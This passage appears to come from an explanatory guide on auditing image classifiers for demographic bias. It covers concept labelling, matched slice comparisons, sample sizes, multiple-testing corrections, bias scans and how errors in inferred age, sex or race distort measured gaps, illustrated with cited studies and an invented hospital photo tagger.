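Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) later added age in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. They trained the same kind of network on different public sets of faces. The network trained on FairFace correctly classified 84 percent of women and 69 percent of men in their twenties, but 58 percent of women and 88 percent of men in their sixties. It may have associated signs of age with being male, which an auditor who sliced the test data by sex alone would not have noticed.

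### Who or what labels the concepts

Human annotators are the obvious choice for building test slices. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues used them to build *FACET*, a benchmark of 32,000 images showing 50,000 people. It covers 52 classes of people, such as nurse, gardener and guitarist, and 13 person attributes, including perceived age group, perceived gender presentation, skin tone and hair type. The researchers shortlisted images by searching the captions for relevant words rather than using a vision model, because a model's biases could have affected which images entered the benchmark.

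Trained annotators then discarded about 80 percent of the shortlist, drew a box around each relevant person and filled in the attributes. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone, and annotators could mark an attribute as "cannot be determined". Someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse could get both labels, in which case the benchmark accepts either answer. When a picture doesn't make a person's job clear, the hospital's auditor could also accept either answer, or look up the job in the staff records.

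Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when they looked more stereotypically female, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they looked more stereotypically male. Detic, an object detector, was better at finding young backpackers than older ones (scores of 45.4 and 29.8) but worse at finding young trumpeters than older ones (22.8 and 38.4). These comparisons hold the class constant but not the clothes, the pose or the background.

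FACET's labels record how people look to strangers. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) object that guessing traits from appearance can entrench stereotypes and harm the people in the pictures. Their dataset, FHIBE, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. These people gave consent and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Collecting the images, including many that did not make the final set, cost nearly $308,500, on top of fixed costs of about $450,000.

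In an audit of stereotyping, perceived traits have an advantage over self-reported ones because the classifier also works only from a person's appearance, just as employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment could infer race only from names. Self-reports are better for finding out which people a system harms.

Since human labels are expensive, auditors often use a model. One option is to train an attribute classifier, a separate network that learns a concept such as "wearing glasses" from labelled examples. It is quick to run, but each new concept needs its own examples, and the network may fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on. (Some researchers put such a network inside a formal proof about another network, where it serves as a specification network.)

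Text-to-image matching needs no further training. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, and the auditor keeps the pictures whose numbers are similar enough to those for "a person in a white coat". This works for any phrase, but somebody has to choose the similarity cutoff. CLIP may also reproduce stereotypes. Xiang and colleagues found that it often got a person's gender wrong when their hairstyle did not fit the stereotype, as with long-haired men. A slice of men selected with CLIP would therefore leave out many who have long hair.

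The auditor can also show each picture to a model that accepts images and ask a question such as "Is this person wearing a white coat?" Questions can describe combinations and relations that are hard to express in a short phrase, such as a person handing a chart to someone in a white coat. These models can be biased too. BLIP-2, an older one, gave the wrong pronouns for women in FHIBE five times as often as for men. Newer models are probably better, but an auditor should check this on some hand-labelled pictures before relying on one.

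Instead of starting from a list of concepts, Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, extract concepts from a model's internal state. They take the list of numbers z that CLIP computes for each small patch of a picture and train a sparse autoencoder on it. This is a small network that converts z into a much longer list,

f(z) = max(0, Wᵀz),

where W is a table of learned weights. Training pushes the network to make most entries of f(z) zero while still being able to reconstruct z from the rest. As a result, each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a beach or a smile. A language model names the entry after looking at the pictures that activate it most, and the average over all patches measures how strongly the concept is present in a picture.

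Choi and Lim checked these concepts against human labels in six datasets using the F₁ score, which is 1 for a labeller that finds every example and raises no false alarms. ConceptScope averaged 0.72, with 0.81 for facial attributes but only 0.55 for emotions. For comparison, they had two older models write captions and asked a language model whether each caption implied the attribute. This method scored 0.43 with BLIP-2 and 0.58 with LLaVA-NeXT.

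The comparison favours ConceptScope because Choi and Lim used labelled examples to pick the best entry and cut-off for each attribute, but did not tune the caption method in this way. A caption can also omit a coat that is in the image. So the result does not show that ConceptScope would beat a current model that is asked about the coat directly.

Choi and Lim also used the concepts to form slices. In ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, about 75 percent of the leatherback turtles are on a beach. They split each class by how strongly its pictures showed the object itself and its usual surroundings, then ran 34 image classifiers on the slices. Accuracy was consistently highest when the pictures showed both strongly and lowest when they showed both weakly.

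| Labeller | What the auditor has to supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Instructions, training and pay | Slow and expensive |
| Attribute classifier | Labelled examples of each concept | Unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of picture |
| Text-to-image matching | A phrase and a cut-off | May share the stereotypes under test |
| Question-answering model | A question | May share the stereotypes under test |
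| Sparse autoencoder | Pictures for training, and examples to find the right entry | Misses concepts that the underlying model does not represent |

An auditor can have a model make a shortlist and pay people to check it. Some checking is always necessary, because wrong labels can create a gap or hide one.

### Comparing matched slices

Suppose the hospital's auditor has 1,000 photos of women and 1,000 of men, and the labeller finds white coats in 30 percent of the women's photos and 70 percent of the men's. A new invented tagger says "doctor" for 80 percent of the people with coats and 10 percent of those without, whatever their sex. It then produces these numbers of "doctor" labels:

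| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In a white coat | 240 of 300 (80%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| Without a white coat | 70 of 700 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Everyone | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

Overall, the tagger labels men as doctors more often than it does women, with a gap of 28 points. But there is no gap when we compare only people in coats or only people without them. The overall gap arises because the tagger responds to coats and more of the men are wearing one.

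Matched slices agree on chosen concepts, as the two slices of people in coats do. With many concepts there are too many slices to read one by one, and an auditor may prefer a single number. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, study weighted comparisons for this purpose. Here the auditor would give each man in a coat a weight of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and each man without one a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The weighted group of men then has coats in 30 percent of its photos, like the women, and the tagger's rate for it is 31 percent.

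Suppose a second tagger labels 60 percent of the women in coats and 85 percent of the men in coats as "doctor". Matching doesn't remove this 25-point gap, so coats cannot explain it. The tagger may be using sex or something else that differs between the two slices, such as how often a badge is visible.

Matching has helped to explain a contradiction between real benchmarks. When Xiang and colleagues tested software that detects people in pictures, it was more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people on FACET. For one detector, accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images that showed most of the body, the differences between skin tones were no longer statistically significant. This fits their conclusion that hidden body parts cause most of the disparity. However, this subset contains fewer images, which by itself makes a real difference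 harder to detect.

### Which concepts to match on

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias arises when the auditor fails to match on relevant evidence, such as the badges, and can make a tagger look stereotyped when it is not. Included-variable bias arises when the auditor matches on something that should not count as a justification, and can hide discrimination.

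Their main legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, even though the job didn't need one, and this drastically limited how many of its Black employees were eligible. Matching on education would have hidden the effect, just as matching on neighbourhood would hide redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods.

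The first tagger shows how this could happen with photographs. Suppose half the women and half the men in the pictures are doctors, and the hospital's photographer tends to hand men a white coat because he assumes they are doctors. The stereotype then influences who wears a coat. Matching on coats treats the photographer's assumption as legitimate evidence, so the overall gap of 28 points looks justified although it has no basis in people's jobs.

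Proxies cause a similar problem. If women smile more often in staff portraits and a tagger treats smiling as a sign of a nurse, the auditor should not match on smiling, because it is not real evidence of a person's job. A concept is suitable for matching when it is real evidence for the label and the stereotype did not help produce it. The auditor has to ask the staff how people in this hospital come to wear white coats before deciding whether to match on them.

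Instead of choosing controls one at a time, Jung and colleagues propose comparing people who have a similar estimated probability of the relevant outcome, based on all the available information. For the tagger, this would mean comparing women and men who are equally likely to be doctors given everything known about them. A coat would then affect the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the person's job.

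Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded variable. The method cannot correct for unrecorded evidence, so they also check how strong such evidence would have to be to change the result. The method also needs reliable outcomes, which for the tagger means staff records.

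Software can suggest which concepts to consider. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, group similar phrases from image captions into concepts and measure how often two concepts occur together. They use the phi coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated concepts and 1 for concepts that always appear together. For coats and men in the example, it is

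φ = (700 × 700 − 300 × 300) / (1,000 × 1,000) = 0.4.

Even a weak association may be worth checking. In one large dataset, φ between kites and people was only 0.102, but a classifier trained to recognise kites was 97.9 percent accurate on images with people and 94.7 percent on those without. Zhang and colleagues let a person review the list because the coefficient does not show whether an association is a problem. Visible teeth, for example, are associated with smiles for a harmless reason.

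ConceptScope tries to automate part of this judgement. It covers the part of the picture that shows a concept, then shows only that part, and measures how each change affects CLIP's confidence in the class. Concepts that strongly affect this confidence count as essential to the class, and the others count as context. This would be risky in an audit of stereotypes, because if CLIP associates nurses with women, the method could classify "woman" as essential to the class "nurse".

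Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating how the data came about before interpreting any gap. Even if as many women as men are doctors, the best possible tagger will generally have unequal error rates when the female doctors wear coats less often than the male ones. If the test photos come from publicity material whose editors preferred certain kinds of people in certain jobs, the overall and matched comparisons may both fail to hold for the staff as a whole. The auditor can't detect this from the photos alone, so they need to ask how the editors chose them.

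The overall gap is worth reporting alongside the matched one. Vecchione and colleagues explain that tight controls help show that a decision maker is using a trait, which American law calls disparate treatment. Most audits of algorithms instead measure disparate impact, which is how differently groups fare given the natural differences between them. The first tagger shows no sign of disparate treatment by sex once the auditor matches on coats, but its impact on women could still be a reason not to use it.

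### How many pictures a slice needs

Another set of photos from the same hospital would give slightly different rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates in two slices with n₁ and n₂ photos, the usual 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

For the second tagger, with rates of 60 and 85 percent and 200 photos in each slice, the gap is 25 ± 8 points. With 20 photos in each, it is 25 ± 27 points, so the data are compatible with any gap from zero to about 50 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many photos, and a margin of 5 points would require about 565 per slice. The formula assumes that the photos are independent, so 200 photos of 40 people would give a wider margin than 200 photos of 200 people.

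Each additional concept makes the slices smaller. Of the auditor's 1,000 photos of women, 300 show a white coat. If a tenth of those women are over 65, 30 photos remain, and if a third of these show a visible badge, 10 remain. Public benchmarks have the same problem. According to Xiang and colleagues, dividing FACET by gender and age gives nine groups with a median of 2,070 images. Dividing it by skin tone as well gives 82 groups with a median of 284. In FHIBE, age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone define 1,234 groups with a median of nine images.

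*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that analysts often drop such small groups or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide harm to the people in them. It proposes fitting one regression across all the groups, so that data from larger groups informs the estimates for smaller ones, and reports reliable estimates for some groups of fewer than 25. The method relies on the groups following a common pattern. If a tagger treats older women in coats in a way that its treatment of older people and of women wouldn't predict, the regression could smooth out the difference.

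The formula above is an approximation that works poorly for very small slices. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the bootstrap, a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the data, also works poorly for them. The paper develops a test that adjusts to the size of the group. It also warns that auditors who ignore the uncertainty may mistake random variation for bias in small groups and overlook small but real disparities in large ones.

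*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this test and counts only the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error. By that standard, the second tagger's gap would count as roughly 17 points with 200 photos per slice and as zero with 20. A zero like this means the auditor has too little evidence, so the report should not present it as a finding of equal treatment. The auditor needs to collect more photos of the people in question.

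### False alarms from testing many slices

An auditor who compares enough slices will find a gap even if the tagger treats all groups alike. At the usual 5 percent significance level, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Comparing every pair of 50 groups takes 1,225 comparisons, of which about 61 would look significant by chance.

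The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Xiang and colleagues used it to find the groups that models worked best and worst for, leaving out groups with fewer than ten people. With 1,225 comparisons, a gap is significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 24,000 tries. The second tagger's gap easily passes with 200 photos per slice, but with 20 it would not be significant even if it were the only comparison. But such a strict threshold also rejects many real but moderate gaps.

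*meval* (2025), a set of software tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, chooses which groups to display by ranking them on both the size of the performance gap and the strength of the evidence for it. This makes a long list easier to read, but the gaps at the top tend to be exaggerated because they rank highly partly by chance. An auditor can guard against this by measuring those gaps again on new photos.

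Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, offer a method that searches a very large number of slices and allows for the size of the search. Their Conditional Bias Scan works on a table with one row per person. A slice can include any combination of values for each attribute, so just four attributes with 2, 3, 4 and 6 values define 19,845 slices. The authors tested the scan on court records, but an auditor could give it a table of concept labels, with one row per photo. It would then work like this:

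1. Choose the kind of unfairness to look for. To find female doctors whom the tagger misses, the auditor would keep only the photos of doctors and look for unusually few "doctor" labels among the women.
2. Estimate how often the tagger would say "doctor" for each woman if sex made no difference. The scan learns this from the men, weighted so that their other attributes resemble the women's, much like the weights for coats above.
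3. Search for the slice of women whose actual labels differ most from these estimates. The scan starts from a random slice, improves one attribute at a time until the score stops rising, and repeats this from many starting points.
4. Run a permutation test, which repeats the search on shuffled data in which the protected attribute has no effect, and check whether the original slice scores higher than nearly all the best slices from the shuffled data.

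The score in step 3 rewards both large gaps and large slices. If Iᵢ is 1 when the tagger says "doctor" for woman i and 0 otherwise, and Îᵢ is the estimate for her, the score of a slice S is

F(S) = max over q of Σ [ Iᵢ log q − log(qÎᵢ − Îᵢ + 1) ],

where the sum runs over the women in S and q is the factor by which their odds of a "doctor" label differ from the estimate. Suppose the estimate for women in coats is 85 percent and the actual rate is 60 percent. The slice then scores about 37 with 200 photos and 3.7 with 20.

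The fourth step corrects for multiple testing because each search of the shuffled data has as many chances to find an accidental gap as the original search. A gap that arose by chance will usually not exceed the largest gaps found in the shuffled data.

Boxer and colleagues applied the scan to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Earlier analyses had found that it wrongly rated Black defendants "high risk" more often than others. The scan found the strongest evidence of this among Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44 percent of Black men "high risk", compared with 19 percent of other men. When women were included, the figures were 42 percent for Black defendants and 20 percent for others, so narrowing the slice to men changed them only slightly.

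The result for age was more surprising. Overall, older and younger defendants with the same risk score reoffended at similar rates. But among men with at most five earlier offences, those aged 25 and over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. COMPAS therefore overestimated the risk for these older men relative to the younger ones, and a comparison by age alone did not show this.

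In simulations where Boxer and colleagues planted a bias in a random slice, the scan located it more accurately than two earlier methods. But when they made the outcome more common in a slice without adding any bias, versions of the scan that compare error rates still reported bias. Separation has the same weakness. The estimates in step 2 also depend on a good statistical model of how the groups differ.

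The scan compares women with men who are similar in every other attribute in the table, so it controls for attributes that are consequences of the stereotype as well as those that are evidence. If the table has a column for coats and the photographer handed them out by sex, the scan will miss the effect, as the matched slices did. It also searches only combinations of concepts already in the table, so finding a slice that nobody has thought to name takes a different kind of search.

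## What happens when the concept labels are wrong

Matched slices, margins of error and searches for the worst slice all treat the concept labels as correct. But any labeller will put some women in the men's slice and overlook some white coats. These mistakes can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, or make one appear where none exists.

### Why auditors infer age, sex and race

Records of how people describe themselves would avoid many of these mistakes, but auditors often have none. In the United States, credit card companies and car lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race, yet they cannot require applicants to state it (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Many online platforms choose not to collect such data because of privacy concerns, and only a few US states publish voter lists that include race (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025,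 *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*). So companies and auditors infer these traits from other information. LinkedIn estimates age from graduation dates and gender from first names, and Airbnb has people judge users' race from their names and photos.

American regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to racial group r:

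P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group who live in that area. BISG supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because the method seemed to overstate racial disparities.

European law now gives companies more freedom to use real records. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, and the article has been in force since 27 July 2026. It replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and lets providers and deployers of any AI system exceptionally process "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. As defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include ethnic origin,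 health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Companies may process such data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also secure the data, record why they needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Except for providers of high-risk systems, the article allows companies to search for bias but does not require them to. Because the company must keep the data from other parties, an independent auditor may have to let the company run the comparison.

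### Errors unrelated to the classifier's output

Suppose the hospital's tagger applies the label "doctor" to 60 percent of the men in a test set and 40 percent of the women. The labeller sorts the pictures into slice A, supposedly women, and slice B, supposedly men. A fraction p of slice A really are women, and a fraction q of slice B really are men. Assume that, among people of the same sex, the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the tagger's output. The tagger then applies "doctor" to the men in slice A as often as to other men.

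If the tagger's true rates are r_W for women and r_M for men, the rates in the two slices are

slice A: p × r_W + (1 − p) × r_M

slice B: q × r_M + (1 − q) × r_W

and subtracting the first from the second gives

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × (r_M − r_W).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the tagger predicts "doctor" for 42 percent of slice A and 56 percent of slice B. The observed gap is therefore 14 points, while the true gap is 20. Errors of this sort can hide a gap but cannot create one where the true gap is zero. If p + q = 1, the labels contain no information about sex and the observed gap is always zero.

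The fractions p and q depend on how common each group is, as well as on the labeller's accuracy. If a test set has 100 women and 900 men, and the labeller correctly labels 90 percent of each group, it labels 90 women and 90 men as women, so p is only 0.5. Since q is 0.99, a true gap of 20 points is measured as about 10. Slices for rare combinations, such as older women in white coats, are especially prone to this error.

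The formula covers errors in the protected concept. Errors in a concept that the auditor matches on can create a gap even when they are random. The tagger in the earlier example applies the tag "doctor" to 80 percent of people in white coats and 10 percent of people without, whatever their sex. In the test set, 300 of 1,000 women and 700 of 1,000 men wear coats. If a labeller gets 10 percent of the coat labels wrong at random, the "women in coats" slice will contain 270 women who wear one and 70 who don't, and the men's slice will contain 630 men who wear one and 30 who don't. The tagger applies "doctor" to 66 percent of the women's slice and 77 percent of the men's, so the matched comparison shows a gap of 11 points even though the tagger's output doesn't depend on sex.

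### Tests that allow for labeller error

Some statistical tests take the labeller's error rate into account. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, developed one for face datasets. It tests who is in a dataset, not how a classifier treats them. To check whether a group has its expected share, they proceed as follows:

1. Measure the labeller's accuracy on pictures that people have labelled by hand.
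2. If the accuracy is 90 percent, replace a random 10 percent of the automatic labels with values drawn from the expected distribution, such as half men and half women.
3. Run the significance tests, repeat the whole procedure with new random replacements, and take the median p-value.

When the researchers allowed for labeller error, 20 of 135 such tests found no significant departure from the expected shares, compared with six when they ignored it. A related procedure compares the ages and skin types of the men and women in a dataset. Allowing for labeller error changed 88 of its 126 results, 84 of them towards finding no difference. Even with this allowance, 11 of 70 comparisons on a set of computer-generated faces found a difference that the full set of hand-made labels did not support.

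The replacements bias the data towards showing no difference, so a difference that still appears is fairly convincing, but a pass is only weak evidence that there is none. Lafargue and colleagues accept this because they think too many false alarms would discourage people from using the tool.

Imana and colleagues correct in the opposite direction. They study whether a platform shows one of two job advertisements to relatively more men, when the auditor must infer the sex or race of the audience. In their simulations, an auditor who ignored the inference errors missed real skew when the sample or the skew was small. Their method estimates how the error rates carry over from the targeted audience to the people who saw the advertisement, and adjusts the measurement to make it more sensitive. By the formula above, this approach is better for auditing a classifier's outputs when the errors are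 unrelated to the output, because such errors have already shrunk the gap and adding random ones would shrink it further.

### Errors related to the output

Chen and colleagues use two invented lenders to show how labelling errors can exaggerate a gap. The auditor doesn't know anyone's race and infers it from the neighbourhood, counting everyone in the high-income area as group a and everyone in the low-income area as group b.

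| Neighbourhood and true group | People | First lender approves | Second lender approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, group a | 70 | 100% | 70% |
| High income, group b | 30 | 100% | 80% |
| Low income, group a | 30 | 0% | 20% |
| Low income, group b | 70 | 0% | 30% |

The first lender approves 70 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b, a gap of 40 points. The auditor sees 100 percent approved in one area and none in the other, and reports a gap of 100 points. The second lender favours group b at each income level, but group b is poorer, so group a's approval rate is still 10 points higher. The auditor reports a gap of 46 points.

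In both cases 70 percent of each inferred group really belongs to it. If the errors had been unrelated to approval, the formula would have given gaps of 16 and 4 points. But the auditor wrongly assigns to group a the members of group b who live in the richer area, and they get loans more often. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups this way generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that varied strongly with the probability cut-off.

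In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (March 2026) separate the two effects using data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race when they registered. They linked each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of that age and sex in the same postcode, then inferred race from first name, surname and address with an extension of BISG. Of the voters inferred to be Black, 73.9 percent had described themselves as Black. The figure for White voters was 86.1 percent.

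The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than White voters. For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported group, which removes any other connection between premiums and labelling errors.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
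| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone shrank every gap, because the White voters in each inferred group pulled its average towards their own. For Black voters, the two-group formula gives a factor of 0.739 + 0.861 − 1 = 0.60 and a gap of $1.59, close to the $1.71 that the researchers found with five groups. But with the actual premiums, the gap for Black voters rose above its true value. The method tends to assign people to the group that is most common in their area, and premiums also vary by area. The gap was still exaggerated after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

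These premiums differ only by postcode, age and sex, so errors tied to a person's address probably matter more than usual. But the results show that one labeller can overstate the gap for some groups and understate it for others in the same audit, so an auditor cannot assume that inferred labels err on the safe side. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

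### Why the most accurate labeller may not be the best

Choosing the labeller with the highest accuracy does not reliably give the best estimate of a gap, as Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, found. They trained seven classifiers to guess a person's sex from the other columns of the Adult census dataset and used each of them to audit the same income model. The true gap between the sexes in true positive rates was 11.5 points. Five of the results were:

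| Classifier used to infer sex | Accuracy | Estimated gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all columns | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Small neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three columns | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate of the seven came closest to the truth, the most accurate came second closest, and the third most accurate nearly doubled the gap. All seven were within two points of each other in accuracy, so the experiment shows only that small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to which will come closest.

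This is because the measured gap depends partly on which people the labeller gets wrong. Suppose there are 500 women and 500 men, and a labeller mislabels 50 of each. It is 90 percent accurate, p and q are both 0.9, and a gap of 20 points appears as 16. A second labeller recognises every woman but marks 110 men as women. It is only 89 percent accurate, but p is 0.82 and q is 1, so the gap appears as 16.4. Awasthi and colleagues prove that under some conditions the best labeller divides its errors as unevenly as possible between the groups. Their proof and the formula both assume that the errors are unrelated to the output.

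### When the labeller shares the classifier's stereotype

That assumption is hardest to defend when the labeller and the audited classifier have learned the same stereotype. Suppose a tagger labels everyone in a white coat, and nobody else, "doctor". The test set has 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group wear white coats, so the tagger labels half of each group "doctor". The labeller associates coats with men, so it labels 10 women in coats as men and 10 men without coats as women. It is 90 percent accurate, but 40 percent of the people it labels women and 60 percent of those it labels men are in coats. The audit therefore reports a 20-point gap between the sexes, although the tagger's true rates are equal.

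Awasthi and colleagues prove that an audit can report a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, for a classifier that has no gap, even when the audit uses the most accurate possible labeller. For this to happen, the labeller must divide the people whose true answer is positive exactly as the classifier does. Their example is artificial, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

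A weakness shared by the labeller and the classifier can also hide a real gap. Suppose a tagger recognises 90 percent of male doctors and of younger female doctors, but only 50 percent of older female doctors. With 100 male doctors and 50 women in each age group, the true gap between the sexes is 20 points. If the labeller labels half of the older women as men, as a network that associates signs of age with being male might do, 25 older women move into the men's slice. The tagger's recognition rate is then 77 percent in the women's slice and 82 percent in the men's, so the measured gap falls to 5 points. If the same number of women had been mislabelled independently of the tagger's output, the gap would have fallen only to 16 points.

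Wrong labels are most dangerous when an auditor labels the pictures with the model under test, or with one trained on similar pictures. The labels then agree with the classifier's outputs, so the auditor has no reason to doubt the results. CLIP's mistakes about long-haired men show that image models do have stereotypes.

### Apparent and self-described traits

Another objection is that labellers see only how a person looks, which may not match their sex or age. In Lafargue and colleagues' study, three annotators sorted every face as a man or a woman, and the researchers acknowledge that this did not adequately represent transgender people. Awasthi and colleagues warn that misgendering can cause substantial harm. They add that a model built to infer demographics for an internal audit may later be used for other purposes.

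Apparent sex is the right reference for testing whether the tagger stereotypes people who look like women. In that case, p is the share of slice A whom most viewers would take for women. A man whom viewers take for a woman belongs in that slice, provided the auditor calls it "perceived as women" and makes no claim about who he is. Self-reports are the right reference for testing whether women are worse off because of the tagger, and labelling him a woman would then be an error.

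Adjusting with p and q cannot recover a group that the labeller has no category for. A stereotyping classifier may treat people worst when their appearance does not match how they describe themselves, and an audit with two apparent sexes would spread these people over both slices. To find out whether the classifier treats them worse, the auditor has to ask people how they describe themselves, which at the hospital means asking the staff for their consent. The same applies to age, except that the hospital probably has the staff's dates of birth.

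### Hand checks, weights, bounds and a second labeller

The most useful remedy is to have people check a random sample of the labels, and an audit usually needs some such sample. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if the auditor never sees people's sex and their true answers in the same data, the data can fit both a classifier with no gap and one with the largest possible gap. The only exception is a classifier that already predicts as well as possible.

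The auditor should draw the sample separately for each output within each slice. In the example where the labeller and the tagger both respond to coats, checking every picture would give these numbers:

| Labeller's slice and tagger's output | Pictures | Really women | Really men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Women", tagged "doctor" | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| "Women", tagged "nurse" | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| "Men", tagged "doctor" | 60 | 10 | 50 |
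| "Men", tagged "nurse" | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Adding up the columns shows that the tagger said "doctor" for 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men, so the false gap disappears. An auditor who checked each slice as a whole would find p = q = 0.9, divide the observed 20 points by 0.8 and report a gap of 25 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 20.

With a larger test set, a random sample from each row is enough to estimate these shares. If 90 of 100 pictures sampled from a row are correct, the margin of error for that share is about 6 points. Awasthi and colleagues also propose an algorithm that chooses which items to check, and they report that it requires checking significantly fewer items than other approaches. Checkers will sometimes disagree. Lafargue and colleagues had to merge two of the six skin types because their annotators rarely agreed on which was which.

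Probability weights use the labeller's uncertainty. A picture that the labeller gives a 70 percent chance of showing a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman and 0.3 of a man, instead of being counted entirely in one slice. Chen and colleagues propose this estimator for lending. For their first lender, it gives exactly the true gap of 40 points, because approval there depends only on the neighbourhood. For the second lender, it gives 18 points, which is still above the true gap of 10 but much closer than 46.

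The weighted estimate is correct on average when the classifier's output does not depend on the group among cases for which the labeller used the same information. A stereotyping classifier violates this condition. If the second lender had favoured group a within each neighbourhood, the weighted estimate would have been too low. On the mortgage data, the estimate did tend to understate the disparity. The probabilities also have to be right. For example, 70 percent of the pictures with a score of 0.7 should show women. An auditor can test this on the hand-checked sample.

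Without assumptions about how errors relate to outputs, the auditor can only calculate bounds. Xin and colleagues describe work by Kallus and co-authors showing that proxies alone generally determine a range of possible disparities, not a single value. The example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 shows how wide the range can be. Suppose each slice has 100 pictures. Slice A contains 10 men and has 42 pictures tagged "doctor", while slice B contains 20 women and has 56 pictures with that tag.

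- If the tagger said "doctor" for all 10 of those men and none of those 20 women, the true rates are 73 percent for men and 29 percent for women, a gap of 44 points.
- If it said "doctor" for none of the men and all of the women, the rates are 40 percent for men and 56 percent for women, a gap of 16 points in the other direction.

The observed 14 points are compatible with any value in between. More pictures labelled the same way would not narrow the range, but hand-checking the 30 misplaced people would settle it, if the auditor knew who they were.

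An easier way to detect label errors is to repeat the audit with a second labeller trained on other data. If the gap changes substantially, at least one set of labels is distorting it. If the gap stays the same, that is some reassurance, but the two labellers can share a stereotype that is common in photographs everywhere. Lafargue and colleagues had no true ages for their generated faces, so they compared two networks' guesses, which matched for 73 percent of the faces. Both networks could therefore be right for at most 73 percent of the faces, but even perfect agreement would not have shown that either was accurate.

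The second labeller helps most if it and the classifier rely on different evidence. Awasthi and colleagues note that the labeller's errors are unrelated to the classifier's output when the two use features that are independent within each group. For the hospital, this suggests cropping each picture to the face before labelling sex, so that the coat cannot affect the label. The tagger may still respond to the face, so the auditor would need to hand-check some of these labels too.

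## Searching for biased slices that nobody has named

By testing named slices, an auditor can check only for biases they already suspect. Suppose the hospital's tagger labels women doctors correctly unless there is a child in the picture, in which case it labels them "nurse". An auditor who has labelled the pictures for sex, age, coats and badges will see a gap between women and men but won't be able to explain it. Boxer and colleagues' scan wouldn't reveal the explanation either, because none of these labels records whether a child is in the picture.

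*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes how models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The models therefore often make mistakes about patients without a drain, and a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. The records that come with the X-rays may not mention drains, so an auditor cannot simply look these patients up.

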